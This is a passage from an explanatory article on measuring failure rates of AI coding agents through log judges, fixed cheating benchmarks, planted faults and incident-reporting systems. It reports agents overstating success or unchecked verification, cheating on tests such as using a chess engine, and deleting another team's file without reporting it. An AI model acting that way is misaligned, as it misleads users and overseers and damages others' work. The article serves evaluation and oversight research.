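A judge can also estimate a failure rate without using pushback. Baumann and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Transluce, an AI research organisation, which found severe overstatements of success in 1.8 percent of SWE-chat sessions. The study covered 8,600 sessions in total, including some from Transluce's own use of coding agents.

A language model compared what the agent told the user with the evidence in the log. It counted a claim as overstated if the log contradicted it, or if the agent said it had verified something it had never checked. The claim still counted if the agent admitted the mistake three turns later. An overstated claim was severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going into production. A second model then made the best case against each severe finding and could overturn it.

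Transluce designed the method mainly to avoid false alarms among severe cases, and told the judge to treat doubtful cases as not severe. The true rate could therefore be higher than the measured one, but at a rate this low, the correction depends heavily on the judge's error rates. In one invented example, the judge catches 40 percent of severe cases and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of other sessions, which gives a corrected rate of 4.3 percent of sessions. In another, it catches 80 percent and wrongly flags 1.5 percent, which gives a corrected rate of 0.4 percent.

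Tang and colleagues' counts work out to about 18 episodes of inaccurate self-reporting per 100 command-line sessions. This is ten times Transluce's figure, even though Tang and colleagues' counts include only failures that drew pushback. The two results are compatible because Tang and colleagues also included ordinary cases, such as an agent calling a feature finished when one button doesn't work. Any failure rate should be reported with the threshold for counting a failure.

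Transluce warns against using its results to compare models, because each model handled a different, non-random set of sessions. A model that developers trust with deployments has more opportunities for a severe overstatement than one they use for small edits. Dividing by the number of sessions doesn't remove that difference. Transluce says researchers would have to replay the same tasks with each model to compare them fairly.

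### Tests with a fixed number of trials

In a controlled test, researchers choose the denominator in advance and give every agent the same work:

failure rate = runs with a failure / all runs

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The test counts this immediately, whereas a developer might not have objected for days.

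Such tests are small. Faisal reports that each variant of a scenario runs five times and that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent, with an interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent. That interval is narrow enough to separate the model from Gemini 4 Hydrogen but too wide to rank it confidently against models with similar scores.

The larger difficulty is applying test results to ordinary work, because Gray Swan gives each scenario equal weight, but real tasks do not occur equally often. If an agent cheats in 40 percent of runs in one scenario and never in another, its average is 20 percent. If the first kind of task makes up 1 percent of a developer's tasks and the second makes up the rest, the agent would cheat on 0.4 percent of them. Session logs could supply the weights if someone sorted real tasks into the same categories.

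The wording of a task can change the result even more. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra that a test would measure its own ability at chess, and left a chess engine available. The model used the engine in 20 of 20 games. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that excluded outside help, the model used it in 0 of 5. This difference is unlikely to be chance, and it suggests that the first result partly measured how the model read an ambiguous instruction. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found a smaller effect across 22 models and 1,518 individually checked runs, where stricter instructions cut cheating on security tasks from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. A rate from a fixed test therefore applies to that test's instructions, and developers' instructions vary far more.

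Fixed tests have one clear advantage over logs because their designers can make failures easy to recognise. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds shortcuts into command-line tasks so that software detects when an agent takes one. No language model has to judge the run, so Rogan and Gladen's correction is unnecessary. The method can detect only the shortcuts its designers included.

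### A reference set for coding agents

None of these methods shows whether a disproportionality flag on complaints can be trusted. To test that, researchers would need a reference set of true and false cases, like those that exist for drugs.

Documented regressions could supply some of the true cases. For Claude Code's reasoning bug, for example, a method should flag complaints about forgetting soon after March 26. The false cases could be failure types that the same fault could not have affected, such as login problems. If both come from the same dates, a method that mistakes publicity for a fault will score badly. Researchers could then measure how many true and false cases the method flags and how long it takes. They should use only complaints that arrived before the vendor announced the cause.

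Vendors often find regressions because users complain, so testing a complaint-based method on past regressions would exaggerate how well it works. Some drug reference sets have the same circularity. Regressions that engineers found through their own tests are fairer test cases. There are also too few past regressions for a precise test. With 10 true cases and 30 false ones, a measured AUC of 0.80 would be uncertain by about 0.18 in either direction, too wide a range to distinguish a mediocre method from an excellent one.

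A vendor could fill the gap by planting faults. It could give consenting testers a version of the agent that forgets an instruction in a known share of sessions, then see when the flag appears. This would also give a direct estimate of the reporting probability. If testers objected to 12 of 40 planted failures, the estimate would be 30 percent, with an interval from about 18 to 45 percent. Anthropic measured something similar in its experiment with a dangerous permission request. However, people who know they are in a study may behave differently than they do in their own work.

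Planting faults in existing logs takes less work. HackBench did this for 128 of its 169 runs, inserting cheating commands into complete logs and changing the later output to match. Edited logs can test whether a judge finds a failure, but they can't show whether a developer would have complained about it. Simulated users are also a poor substitute for real ones here, because their programmers decide in advance what they will object to.

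### Reporting systems for AI

Some researchers want regulators, who don't have developers' private logs, to collect reports as drug agencies do. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for reporting harmful events involving AI. Companies would have to report a narrow set of severe events, and companies and others could voluntarily report less serious ones. The proposal would give governments information that only companies now have, without requiring regulators to predict every harm.

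Underreporting is a central concern of the design. Gailmard and colleagues warn that companies may comply only superficially if reporting goes against their interests, and that vague or very broad rules can discourage reports or bury useful ones under poor ones. They therefore want the system to protect those who report and penalize those who don't. This should make severe events that a company knows about more likely to be reported, but it can't help with failures that nobody has noticed.

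Two tiers would also bias comparisons between agents. Suppose two agents each cause 100 severe events and 1,000 minor ones, but only the first agent's maker is subject to the mandatory rule. That maker reports 90 severe events and 50 minor ones, while the other reports 20 and 50. The ROR for severe events is (90 / 50) / (20 / 50), or 4.5, although the agents are equally safe. To avoid this bias, analysts should compare mandatory reports only with other mandatory reports.

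Gailmard and colleagues say any such system must specify the events, the information in each report, who reports, when, who sees the reports, and the penalties and protections. Their list has no separate item for a count of use, but a regulator could include one in the information companies must submit. Without that count, the system would resemble existing public collections. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has gathered 3,607 complaints about AI agents, mostly from forums and GitHub, and labels 17.2 percent of them as destructive actions. The site describes its contents as "Reports, not verified events", and the percentage is a share of complaints, not of sessions.

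For coding agents, the most useful count would be turns, broken down by product version and the agent's level of access. Suppose a company reported 12 destructive deletions in 40 million turns with full access, and the reporting probability, estimated from an experiment with planted faults, was 60 percent. The estimated rate would be 12 / (40 million × 0.6), or one deletion in every 2 million turns.
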